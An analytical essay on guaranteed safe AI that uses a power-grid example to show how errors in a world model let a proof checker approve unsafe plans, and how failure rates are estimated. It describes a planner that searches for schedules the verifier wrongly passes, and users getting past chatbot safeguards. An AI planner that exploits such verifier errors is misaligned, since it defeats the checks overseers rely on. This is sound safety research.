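# Errors in the World Models Used to Verify AI: Component Failures or Vulnerabilities?

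## A safety proof and the model of the world it relies on

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for controlling powerful AI systems by mathematical proof. Under these proposals, an AI system submits its plan to a separate procedure, which lets the plan through only after proving that the consequences will be acceptable, or that the chance of an unacceptable one is below some limit. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named the family in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which brought together several research agendas that had developed separately. They argue that testing alone cannot give enough assurance, because testers may miss failures. For example, evaluators spent several months testing ChatGPT before its release, but users got round its safeguards within a day.

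A proof about the consequences of an AI system's actions needs a mathematical description of how the world responds to those actions, called a world model. The model will contain errors, and a proof that relies on it will have the same errors. People disagree about whether to treat these errors as failures that happen at some rate or as weaknesses that an intelligent attacker will look for.

### How a plan gets checked

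Dalrymple and colleagues describe three components. The world model predicts the consequences of an action. The safety specification formally states which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier proves that a plan meets the specification in the world model, or puts an upper bound on the probability that it does not. The AI system that proposes the plans, here called the planner, is separate from these components and can remain a black box, since the guarantee comes from checking its output.

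Take an AI system that schedules power flows on an electricity grid. It decides which power stations generate how much, and so how much current each line carries. Current heats a line, and a line that gets too hot sags and can touch a tree. The specification forbids any line above 90 °C. To check a schedule against that rule, someone has to supply a model that turns currents into temperatures. A very simple one sets the heat that the current produces equal to the heat that the air carries away:

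T = T_air + I²R / h

Here T is the temperature of the line, I is the current, R is the resistance of a metre of line, and h is the heat the air removes from that metre for each degree the line is warmer than the air. Wind raises h. A model used in practice would also include sunlight and the time a line takes to warm up, but this one is enough to show where errors enter. The check then runs as follows.

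1. The planner proposes a schedule for the next hour.
2. The world model converts the schedule into a current and a temperature for every line, with a range of values wherever demand or weather is uncertain.
3. The verifier tries to prove that every line stays at or below 90 °C throughout the hour, in every case that the model allows. Where the model is probabilistic, it tries to prove that the probability of exceeding 90 °C stays under an agreed limit.
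4. If the proof succeeds, the control system carries out the schedule. If not, it refuses the schedule, and the planner tries again or the grid falls back on a more cautious one.

The proof is the easiest part to automate, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Dalrymple and colleagues put the size of a proof checker at a few hundred lines of human-written code. Ammann applies the same idea to power grids in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a British research programme on these methods. Proving directly that a neural network keeps a grid stable may be infeasible, but an AI system can search for a certificate, a compact mathematical object whose existence implies stability. A small trusted program can then check the certificate with little computation, so nobody has to trust the AI system that found it.

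### Why a valid proof can approve a harmful plan

In the grid example, the verifier proves that, given these equations and these values of h, no line in the model exceeds 90 °C. This is a mathematical statement about the model, so the actual weather doesn't affect whether it is true.

Suppose the air is at 25 °C and the model predicts that a line will run 55 degrees warmer, at 80 °C. The verifier proves the schedule safe. But one stretch of the line crosses a sheltered valley, where the air removes a fifth less heat per degree than the model assumes. There the line runs 55 / 0.8 ≈ 69 degrees warmer than the air, at 94 °C. The line overheats even though every step of the proof is correct. This is a **false approval**, in which the verifier approves a plan that is safe in the world model but unsafe in reality.

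The opposite error is a **false rejection**, a plan that is unsafe in the world model and safe in reality. On an exposed ridge the wind might remove a quarter more heat than the model assumes. A predicted rise of 68 degrees, to 93 °C, would really be about 54 degrees, and the line would stay at 79 °C. The verifier refuses the schedule all the same. (It may also refuse a schedule because it ran out of time before finding a proof. That is a limit of the verifier, and a better model would not cure it.)

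False approvals of this kind have already happened in computing. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware they run on. The proofs about the software relied on assumptions about the hardware, and the attacks violated those assumptions.

A harmful plan can also pass verification because the specification is incomplete. A schedule that keeps every line cool by cutting off a hospital satisfies the 90 °C rule, and would pass even with a perfect world model. Errors in the specification are separate from errors in the model, though both can affect the same plan.

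A model error that leads to a false approval can bring down a power line and perhaps black out a region, while one that leads to a false rejection usually means running a more expensive power station for an hour. False approvals are also easier to notice. The control system carries out a falsely approved schedule, so the error may show up in the temperature readings or, failing that, as damage. A falsely rejected schedule never runs, so the operator may never learn that it was fine.

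An engineer can reduce false approvals by accepting more false refusals. For example, an engineer worried about sheltered valleys can lower h by a fifth for every line. The model then predicts 94 °C for the schedule above, and the verifier refuses it. But the permitted current on a line varies with the square root of h, so every line on the grid loses about 11% of its permitted current, even where the old value was right. Making the model conservative enough produces a sound over-approximation, which allows everything the real system can do and possibly more. Such a model rules out false approvals, but the verifier may then refuse so many schedules that the planner is of little use.

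In addition to the proof, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring the system while it runs for signs that the model is inaccurate, and handing control to a trustworthy backup when such signs appear. They also suggest approving plans for a limited period, after which the system must pass verification again or move to a safe mode. Monitoring could work well on the grid because a line takes minutes to heat, so a reading of 86 °C where the model predicted 78 °C leaves time to reduce the current. Monitoring helps less if the sheltered stretch has no sensor, and not at all if the first observable sign of the error is the harm itself.

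Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers to the objection that the world may be too complex to model well enough. First, a model can include its own uncertainty, which then weakens the guarantee by the right amount. Second, an AI system that could reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans would need a fairly predictable world, which people could model too. Third, every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model just makes them explicit. The third answer seems right, and explicit assumptions are an advantage because an outsider can read the value of h and dispute it. The second looks weaker, because a planner has to predict well only along the course of action it selects, whereas the world model has to be right about any course of action the planner might submit.

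### Levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues sort ways of building a world model into six levels by how much safety each would give if it succeeded. The grid examples in the right-hand column are illustrations.

| Level | World model | On the grid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the design of the AI system | A scheduler trained on past operation, with no separate prediction to check |
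| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that turns schedules into temperatures, with no readable account of why |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, tested by whether it gives enough credence to models that humans have made | A system that produces many candidate theories of line heating, tested by whether the engineers' own equation ranks high among them |
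| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have audited in full, possibly after machine learning helped to produce them | Equations linking current, wind and sun to temperature, which grid engineers have read and approved |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical law | A heating model with a proof that it follows from the underlying physics |
| 5 | None. The specification must hold in every possible world | A guarantee about the software alone, for example that it never requests more than a fixed current |

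Engineers already write models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, where they know or control the surroundings. For messier settings, Dalrymple and colleagues expect that machine learning will have to do much of the modelling, but many learned models make confident, wrong predictions in situations unlike their training data. A black-box simulator fitted to ten mild summers might predict a safe 80 °C in a heatwave, even though its data give it no basis for that prediction. The remedy behind Level 2 is to learn a probability distribution over many theories instead of a single theory. Where data are sparse, the theories give different predictions, and the verifier can take that uncertainty into account. Doing this exactly usually takes too much computation, so in practice the distribution has to be approximated, and the approximation can also be wrong.

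False approvals are still possible at Level 4 too. As Dalrymple and colleagues concede, even perfect physics doesn't supply the facts it is applied to. The wind speed in a particular valley and the condition of a thirty-year-old cable aren't contained in any law of thermodynamics, so someone has to measure or infer them.

Level 5 avoids the difficulty by guaranteeing only what holds in any world, so it is a poor fit for the grid's main rule. Whether a line stays below 90 °C depends on the weather, so no guarantee that ignores the weather can cover it. A fixed limit on current holds in any world, but working out which current is safe still takes a model of heating.

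One system can combine strict models of its own equipment with looser models of the people around it. For human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of things people might do and requiring the plan to be safe for each of them. The grid model does not have to predict when households will switch on their kettles if the schedule is safe for any demand between two bounds.

The levels grade how people built and checked a model, not how accurate it is. A black-box simulator at Level 1 may predict line temperatures better on an ordinary day than audited equations at Level 3. But the audit gives people a chance to find the missing valley before a schedule depends on it.

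### Where the approach stands in late 2026

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, the programme that Dalrymple launched. It began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. According to Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, the original aim was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verifying "gatekeepers". The grid example is close to that original plan, since an archived call in ARIA's *Funded projects* invited organisations to use the gatekeeper for tasks such as optimising energy networks.

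The programme has since changed direction. ARIA dropped an £18 million project to develop specialised machine learning for the purpose. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon acquire most of the needed skills anyway. ARIA then cancelled a second round of funding for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical equipment, but let the existing projects finish. According to the programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, these applications were meant to demonstrate a much less risky way of deploying AI than a general-purpose chat service. ARIA cancelled the round because the case for them had assumed that high-risk AI might not become openly available, an assumption it now considers false.

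In her May 2026 thesis, Ammann moves the £18 million into tools for modelling and proof and makes cybersecurity the first application. She also judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Energy dispatch now appears only in an appendix of possible domains, and ARIA has not decided whether to open another call for applications in 2027. The cybersecurity call that ran until July 2026 had one track for building verified components and another for attacking them, and ARIA has since opened rolling funding for the building track. Some physical-world work continues, including by a team that has interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how those chains operate. But in mid-2026 ARIA still listed grid balancing as something it might demonstrate, not as a result.

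Software is the easier place to start, since people designed the processor that a program runs on and can write down how it should behave. As a precedent, Ammann cites an American military research programme in which formally verified software on real systems, including a manned helicopter, withstood sustained attack by expert testers.

AI has become much better at writing proofs. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes how a team and its AI agents verified the compiled encryption library behind the messaging application Signal. The agents first drafted formal definitions of the processor's instructions, its memory and the operating system's processes, which are the world model in this case. They then produced about 5.3 million lines of formal proof that the machine instructions behave as specified. If one of the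 definitions misdescribes the chip, the proof can still be valid, but it will not reveal the error. Ammann expects that, in general, as proofs become easier to produce, people will have to trust only the specifications and the assumptions around them, and will need to audit those carefully.

### Two ways to treat an error in the model

A safety engineer would treat the error about the sheltered valley as a component that sometimes fails. The error does harm only when still air coincides with a heavy current on that line, and the engineer can estimate from weather records and past schedules how many hours a year that happens. The engineer then compares the resulting failure rate with the rate society will accept, and adds margins, sensors or backups until it is low enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reason this way in a footnote, where they turn an error probability per step into a guarantee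 over a whole plan. Any such rate depends on an assumed pattern of use, which engineers call an operational profile. Here the assumption is that future schedules will load the line heavily in still air about as often as past ones did.

A security engineer would treat the same valley as a vulnerability, an error that someone can deliberately reach and use. They would ask who gains from an overheated line, what that person knows about the model, which inputs they can influence and how much effort they can put in. Still air may be rare, but an attacker can wait for it, so the average number of dangerous hours in a year is a poor guide to the risk. This habit of asking how someone could make a system fail is called the security mindset, and it leads to different repairs, such as removing the error or cutting off access to it. The attacker might be an outsider who tampers with weather readings,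 or the planner itself, which searches large numbers of schedules for one that the verifier will pass.

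## Treating model errors as component failures

Insulators on a power line sometimes crack, and a safety engineer can look up how often insulators of that type fail. To treat the world model as another component, the engineer needs a similar rate for the model's errors, per hour, step or plan.

Dalrymple and colleagues reason this way in much of their paper. They note that regulators hold aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices to exceptionally strict standards, and argue that AI systems that could do as much damage should meet standards at least as strict. Society could set the required level with a *societal risk curve*, which gives the acceptable yearly frequency of harmful events of each size. A curve for the grid might allow one overheated line every ten years but only one regional blackout every 10,000 years. They cite bridge-building as a precedent. About a quarter of the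 bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of civil engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

### From an error per step to a risk per year

The footnote by Dalrymple and colleagues contains a short calculation. Suppose the verifier has proved that a plan stays safe in the model for n steps, and there is reason to believe that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Then

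P(the plan stays safe in reality for n steps) ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ

The plan stays safe as long as the model is right at every step. The model is right at the first step with probability at least 1 − ε. At each later step, it is right with probability at least 1 − ε if it was right at all the earlier ones, so the probabilities multiply.

If the grid's time step is one hour and ε is one in a million, the chance that the model goes wrong at some point in a year of 8,760 hours is at most 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)⁸⁷⁶⁰, or about 0.9%. If a hundred grids each ran at that limit, about one would see a model error each year.

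This calculation is cautious because it counts every model error as a disaster, including false rejections and errors too small to matter. It also works fairly well when errors cluster. For example, calm air may last all night, so an error at midnight makes another at one o'clock more likely. But however the errors are related, the chance of at least one in n steps cannot exceed n × ε, and for the grid that limit is also about 0.9%.

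Engineers of safety-critical software had a version of this method decades ago. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) call it "assumption coverage". The engineer estimates the probability that a modelling assumption holds, and treats the system as failing whenever the assumption is false. In their example, the assumption is that a component can fail only in certain ways, and engineers can probably estimate its probability by testing individual components. The footnote offers no comparable source for ε, and finding one is most of the difficulty in treating model errors as component failures.

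### Does the failure rate have to be zero?

A critic of guaranteed safe AI has objected that its advocates mostly promise proofs strong enough to reduce the failure rate of complex AI systems in the physical world to 0%, rather than offering failure rates. No machine in use today comes with such a proof. The main evidence for this objection is a 2023 paper by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who also co-authored *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argued that an AI system cannot do what is provably impossible, no matter how intelligent it is.

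A defender replied that the 2024 paper makes a more modest claim. The specification can set a limit on a probability, such as the chance of a line exceeding 90 °C. When a formal proof isn't feasible, the verifier can compute a bound on that chance, with a known rate of convergence. The text supports this reply. Dalrymple and colleagues define a guarantee broadly enough to include an upper bound on the probability of harm. When they rank verifiers by strength, they treat a proof of zero probability as a special case of a sound bound. Even that proof holds only relative to the world model, so the ε in the footnote still applies.

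The critic accepted that the paper discusses probabilities, but answered that a loose bound gives little assurance against the worst threats. A DNA synthesis machine with a 1% chance of producing a dangerous pathogen would reassure nobody, particularly if people were trying to misuse it. This seems right, but it supports requiring a very small probability, which need not be zero. Littlewood and Strigini cite the requirement for civil airliners of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. At that limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of even one such failure over 30 years. Society accepts that risk. The harder problem is showing that a system meets the requirement.

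### Fault trees and independence

Engineers often calculate a system's very low failure rate from the higher failure rates of its parts. One common tool for this is the fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of events that could cause it.

For the grid, the accident might be a line that overheats without anyone noticing in time. This happens only if the model predicts too low a temperature and the alarm on the line also fails, so an AND gate joins these two events in the diagram. An OR gate sits under the model's error because the model could be wrong about the wind, the sunlight or the age of the cable, and any one of these mistakes is enough. Small probabilities under an OR gate roughly add up, while those under an AND gate multiply if the events are independent.

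Suppose the model badly underestimates a temperature in one hour out of 10,000, and the alarm fails one time in 1,000. If these failures are independent, they coincide in one hour out of ten million. Dalrymple and colleagues give the general rule that if two redundant components fail independently, each at a rate of at most 1/n, both fail together at a rate of at most 1/n². They suggest it could apply to a self-driving car that detects objects with cameras, radar and laser sensors, or to a group of AI models that screen for malicious inputs.

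Suppose instead that the alarm has no thermometer and calculates the temperature from the current, using the same value of h as the world model. In the sheltered valley, the alarm stays silent in exactly the hours when the model is wrong, and the combined rate is one hour in 10,000, a thousand times the fault tree's estimate.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, show how much can depend on the assumption that failures are independent. They consider three versions of a program, written by separate teams, that vote on every output. The system fails only when at least two versions are wrong about the same input. Each version fails on one input in a million. If the failures are independent, the system fails with probability 3 × 10⁻¹² per input, or about 10⁻⁸ per hour at one input per second. Without independence,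 the hourly probability could be anywhere from zero to about one in a hundred.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that versions fail independently by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, in an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of the inputs. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption at the 99% confidence level. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this partly to some inputs being hard for everybody. If one version fails on an input, the input is probably difficult, so another version is more likely to fail on it too. The sheltered valley would be a difficult input for any heating model fitted to measurements from open ground.

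Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, find clear evidence that separate versions still bring some increase in reliability over a single version. Several independently built world models would therefore be worth having, but a verifier could not justify multiplying their error rates together, because no one knows that their errors are independent.

A test of reasonable length also could not settle whether the errors are independent. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, joint failures would occur at a rate of around 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If the true rate were 10⁻⁷, a thousand times higher, a test lasting a hundred years would most likely see no joint failure, and engineers might conclude that the versions were independent.

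### How long a test would have to run

The other way to find ε is to run the system and count its errors. The best possible result is no failures in N trials. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ᴺ, which equals 5% when N is about 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So after N trials without a failure, an engineer can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/N.

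Dalrymple and colleagues mention a car that drives a million miles without its test driver intervening, and infer that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. The formula above gives only about 63% confidence in that claim. At 95% confidence, we can conclude only that the rate is below three per million miles.

Suppose the grid's operators want the yearly risk from model errors to stay below one in 10,000. Spread over 8,760 hours, this allows an ε of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸. To demonstrate it, they would need 3/ε hours without an error, or roughly 260 million hours (30,000 years). One error during the test would raise the required time to about 47,000 years.

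The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven as its benchmark. To show with 95% confidence that its own rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars about twelve and a half years of driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. Any deaths would raise the required mileage. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, and showing that it is 20% better than the human rate would take 11 billion, or about 500 years for the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety before release by test-driving alone. They recommended other test methods, pilot studies, and regulations designed to change as evidence comes in.

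The table applies the 3/N rule to several targets. The nuclear figure comes from British guidelines, cited by Littlewood and Strigini, that barred assuming a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software.

| Target | Highest acceptable rate | Failure-free running for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car, reported injuries no more frequent than with human drivers | 77 per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
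| Self-driving car, deaths no more frequent than with human drivers | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| Software that shuts down a nuclear reactor | 1 in 10,000 demands | 30,000 demands |
| Grid model, yearly risk of 1 in 100 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour | 300 years |
| Grid model, yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour | 30,000 years |
| Airliner, catastrophic failure | 10⁻⁹ per hour | about 340,000 years |

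Testing many copies at once shortens the wait, but not by enough for the strictest targets. Butler and Finelli give the example of a flight-control system whose allowed probability of failure is 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing, and the first failure among 10,000 copies would still take 114 years.

They are more hopeful about systems that rarely receive inputs in service and that engineers can test much faster. If a system with the same reliability target took one input an hour, and each test lasted a tenth of a second, the expected wait would fall to about 32 years. A grid scheduler may decide only once an hour, but engineers can't speed up its tests in this way, because they have to compare the model with real weather and real cables. A faster test would need to simulate the weather, and the simulator is itself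 a world model, so the test would miss any error common to both models. Old records are more useful. Ten years of temperature readings from 1,000 lines amount to 10,000 line-years, though neighbouring lines share their weather, so the number of independent trials is much smaller.

Engineers could also try to reach a low failure rate by correcting the model whenever it fails, but progress slows. Littlewood and Strigini show this with test data from a military-style command and control system. By the 40th failure, total test time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and by the 130th it was 70 times. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so the remaining ones take longer to find and removing them achieves less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the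 improvement of six experimental programs and found that the last fault that had to be fixed to reach the flight-control target would take tens or hundreds of thousands of years to appear.

Both papers conclude that nobody can demonstrate such low rates for complex software by statistical testing. Littlewood and Strigini add that developers who did reach one would not know it until the product had been in use for a very long time. They don't expect better statistics to help, because the evidence is missing. They also recommend designing the surrounding system so that no single piece of software has to be that reliable, and the British nuclear limit is an example. For the grid, this might mean a separate device on each line that cuts the current at a measured temperature, whatever the world model predicts.

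### Starting from prior evidence

The 30,000-year figure assumes that engineers know nothing about the model before the test starts. In practice they may have audited its equations, derived some of them from physics or used an earlier version for years. Bayesian inference lets them combine this evidence with the test results, but a prior chosen for convenience may be more optimistic than anyone intended.

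Conservative Bayesian inference is a way to limit that danger. Engineers make only a limited claim about the failure rate in advance. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), they usually claim that the rate is below some value g with probability θ, and perhaps also give a lower bound on the rate. The calculation then uses the worst case consistent with that claim.

Suppose the grid engineers are 90% sure that the model's error rate is at most a hundredth of the required ε. The worst case consistent with that claim puts the whole 90% at exactly a hundredth of ε and the remaining 10% just above ε, where it is bad enough to break the requirement but hard to expose by testing. With g = ε/100, Bayes' rule gives the confidence that the model meets the requirement after N hours without an error:

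confidence = 0.9 e^(−gN) / (0.9 e^(−gN) + 0.1 e^(−εN))

This reaches 95% when N is about 0.75/ε, so the test takes about 7,500 years instead of 30,000. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) reduced Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles to 69 million, a saving in the same proportion.

Most of that saving comes from the prior claim. If the engineers had been 95% sure at the outset, they could have claimed 95% confidence without a test. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about someone who needs a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only a thousand. That person must essentially believe the system meets the million-hour requirement before the test begins.

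A long record of successfully building similar systems might justify a strong prior. If a team has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that it will succeed again at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successful world models out of eight would give the 90% in the example. But a world model counts as a success only if its error rate was below the target, and confirming that for even one model would take thousands of years.

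Evidence also loses value when the system or its surroundings change. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) considers a car that has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death and then moves to another, or receives new software. If engineers are certain that the new situation is no more dangerous, the car needs no further testing to support the same claim. If they are 99% sure, it needs about 19 million more miles. If they are 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than the first city required, because a weaker prior claim about how the cities compare has replaced a strong one about the car. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) uses different assumptions and finds that 1,000 failure-free scenarios in the old setting can replace about 120 in the new one.

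World models built by machine learning may change every time someone retrains them, so a grid operator would often face this discount. Conservative inference can also require more testing than other methods when failures do occur. In the 2019 study's example with 43 deaths, it required 10 to 20 times as many miles.

### Why a model error has no fixed rate

Insulators wear out at different times because of many small physical differences, but across thousands of them the failure rate is fairly stable. The value of h for the sheltered valley, by contrast, was wrong from the first day, and it produces the same false prediction whenever still air coincides with a heavy current. Engineers call this a **systematic fault**, a design error that causes the same failure whenever its triggering condition occurs.

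This distinction appears throughout IEC 61508, the main international standard for the safety of electronic control systems. Under the standard, random hardware failures come from physical degradation, while systematic failures have a definite cause and stop only when someone changes the design, the manufacturing process or the way people use the system. Manufacturers have to calculate a rate for random failures. For systematic failures, they mainly have to show that they used careful development methods, with stricter methods for more dangerous applications. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the standard also highly recommends statistical testing of software at the strictest safety level, while acknowledging that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

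Probabilities can still apply to a systematic fault, because the situations that trigger it arrive unpredictably. Butler and Finelli explain this for software. A program is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification, but in use it receives a random sequence of inputs from its environment, so its errors also occur at random. Its error rate therefore describes the program together with its operational profile.

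Suppose the air in the valley is still for 2% of the year and the line carries a heavy current for 1% of it. If the two are unrelated, they coincide for about two hours a year. But heatwaves bring both still air and heavy use of air conditioning. If half of the heavy-current hours fall in still air, the line overheats for about 44 hours a year. If the operator builds a second line and never loads the first one heavily again, the figure drops to zero, even though the error in h is the same in all three cases.

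An ε measured under one profile may be wrong under another. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that engineers had no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. Dalrymple and colleagues raise the same problem with test-driving, since people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they are used to them. They also argue that powerful AI will itself create unprecedented situations, so developers should assume the profile will change. This weakens their footnote, because its ε has to hold for the steps the AI system will actually take. A planner that searches for schedules the verifier will approve chooses those steps, and so changes the profile on which ε depends.

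Every copy of a world model also has the same systematic faults. Replacing a cracked insulator with a new one of the same design fixes the problem for years, but replacing one copy of the model with another would leave those faults in place. If a hundred grids use the same model, a single heatwave could cause false approvals on many of them at once. Each grid's yearly failure rate might look acceptable even if the risk of many grids failing at once does not, because a societal risk curve would limit that risk much more tightly.

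Leveson, who ran the experiment on program versions with Knight, has made a broader criticism of probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates the chance of an accident from the failure rates of components. She argues that accidents in complex systems often happen while every component is working as specified, so a calculation that counts only broken components will miss them. Littlewood and Strigini similarly observe that conventional safety evaluation of hardware ignored design faults, even though many accidents appeared to come from the design of a system or its operating procedures. In the valley, the line overheats even though the cable, the verifier and the control system all work as designed. A fault tree can include the wrong value of h only if somebody has already thought that error might occur.

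## What happens to an error rate when a planner searches

A planner that searches for good schedules can make a rare error common. In the sheltered valley, still air and a heavy current coincide for about two hours a year if they are unrelated. Loading the line heavily all year would raise this to about 175 hours. If the planner loaded the line heavily only in still air, it would rely on a wrong prediction every time. It might do this simply because wind farms stop in still air and the valley line may carry the cheapest replacement power.

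### An average rate and a per-plan bound

The claim that a model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step can mean two things. As an **average rate**, it means that the model was wrong in at most a fraction ε of the situations in which engineers tested it. As a **per-plan bound**, it means that for every plan the planner could submit, the chance of an error at the next step is at most ε, given that the model has been right so far.

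When a search chooses the plan, the (1 − ε)ⁿ result in the footnote by Dalrymple and colleagues needs the per-plan bound, under which no plan's chance of error exceeds ε. The result then holds however the planner chooses. The chance of an error at each step is an average of the individual plans' chances, weighted by how likely the planner is to submit each plan. That average cannot exceed ε, so multiplying the chances of no error over n steps gives at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

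A low average error rate doesn't show that the plan a planner chooses is safe. Suppose there are 10,000 possible schedules for the next hour and the model is wrong about exactly one of them. A planner that picks a schedule at random will be safe with probability 99.99%. But if the planner's search always ends at the faulty schedule, the plan is certain to fail, even though the average error rate is still one in 10,000.

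A per-plan bound also has to hold after we learn that the planner chose that plan, because the planner may have information that the engineers lack. Engineers who know that one of the 10,000 schedules is faulty, but not which one, can reasonably be 99.99% sure of each schedule. But a planner that can identify the faulty one might submit it every time.

That requirement is hard to meet when the model has a systematic fault. It is met only if no plan can bring about the condition that triggers the fault, or if that condition depends on something the planner can neither control nor predict, such as a lull in the wind too brief to forecast.

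A test record supports only an average error rate over the situations that came up in the test. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), makes the related point that the planner's search determines which parts of a learned model matter most. An average rate can still be useful, because some kinds of search raise the error rate much less than others.

### Resubmitting until a plan passes

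The simplest planner generates candidate plans at random and submits them one at a time until the verifier approves one. Suppose that out of a million candidates, the verifier would approve 100 that are safe and do the job, approve 10 that are unsafe, and reject the rest. Those 10 false approvals give an error rate of 1 in 100,000. But the planner stops only when it reaches one of the 110 plans that pass, and 10 of those are unsafe, so the control system carries out an unsafe plan about 9% of the time.

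This filtering effect needs no adversary. If a fraction s of candidates are safe and successful and a fraction f are false approvals, then

share of approved plans that are unsafe = f / (f + s)

The share depends on how f compares with s, so a tiny f doesn't guarantee a small share if s is tiny too. In the table, false approvals stay at 10 per million as the task gets harder.

| Safe, successful plans per million candidates | Approved plans that are unsafe |
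|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 100 | 9% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 1 | 91% |

A more conservative model approves fewer unsafe plans but also fewer safe ones, so it helps only if it removes a larger share of the false approvals than of the safe plans. If a lower value of h eliminated nine of the ten false approvals and half of the 100 safe schedules, 1 in 51 approved schedules would be unsafe, or about 2%.

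The same effect occurs when programmers use AI to write code. They often generate programs until one passes a set of tests, which serve as the verifier. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) point out that resampling cannot lower the probability that a passing program is wrong, so imperfect tests limit accuracy however much computation is used. On two standard sets of programming problems, they found a strong correlation between a language model's accuracy on a single attempt and its rate of false positives. They concluded that no amount of resampling would let a weak model match a sufficiently strong one. When they penalized wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

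Results in mathematics are similar. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic and manual marking of language models' solutions. Automatic marking gave higher scores, the gap persisted however many solutions the models generated, and false positives were more common on harder problems.

A stronger planner could still cause trouble for a verifier. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that stronger models more often produce wrong outputs that pass fixed checks. It may be measuring a different rate from Stroebl and colleagues, whose finding seems to be the opposite. Suppose a strong planner produces 500,000 safe, successful plans per million candidates and 5,000 false approvals. Only 1% of its approved plans are unsafe, against 9% for the planner in the first example. But one in 100 of its bad plans gets past the verifier, compared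 with one in 100,000 in the first example. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* therefore recommends measuring a verifier's error rates again whenever the system generating the outputs changes. It also warns that adding AI judges with shared blind spots can make a wrong answer more likely to be accepted.

### Picking the best of N

Dalrymple and colleagues want safety specifications that a system can satisfy completely, because this relieves the pressure to keep optimising. A planner that only has to keep power lines below 90 °C gains nothing by finding a second schedule that does so. But the operator also wants cheap electricity, so in practice the planner would compare many approved schedules and submit the one with the best score.

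Suppose the world model wrongly approves one candidate plan in a million, and each of these plans outscores every plan it rightly approves. A planner that draws N candidates at random and picks the highest-scoring approved one will choose a wrongly approved plan if it draws at least one, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ᴺ.

| Candidates compared (N) | Chance that the chosen plan is unsafe |
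|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | over 99.99% |

A longer search makes the outcome worse here, unlike in the filtering example, where the unsafe share stayed at 9% no matter how long the planner kept trying.

There is reason to expect the false approval to have the best score, because safety limits cost money. A schedule that respects them has to leave some of the cheap power unused whenever a line is near 90 °C, but a schedule can use that power if an error in the model makes the line look cooler than it is. An error that makes a line look hotter than it is only leads to refusals. The cheapest approved schedule is therefore more likely than most to depend on an error that hides a limit.

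An average rate still gives some protection against this kind of search. Let E be any set of plans, such as the false approvals, and let p be the chance that a single random candidate belongs to E. The chosen plan is one of the N candidates, so it can belong to E only if at least one candidate does. The chance of that is at most the sum of the N individual chances:

P(the chosen plan is in E) ≤ N × p

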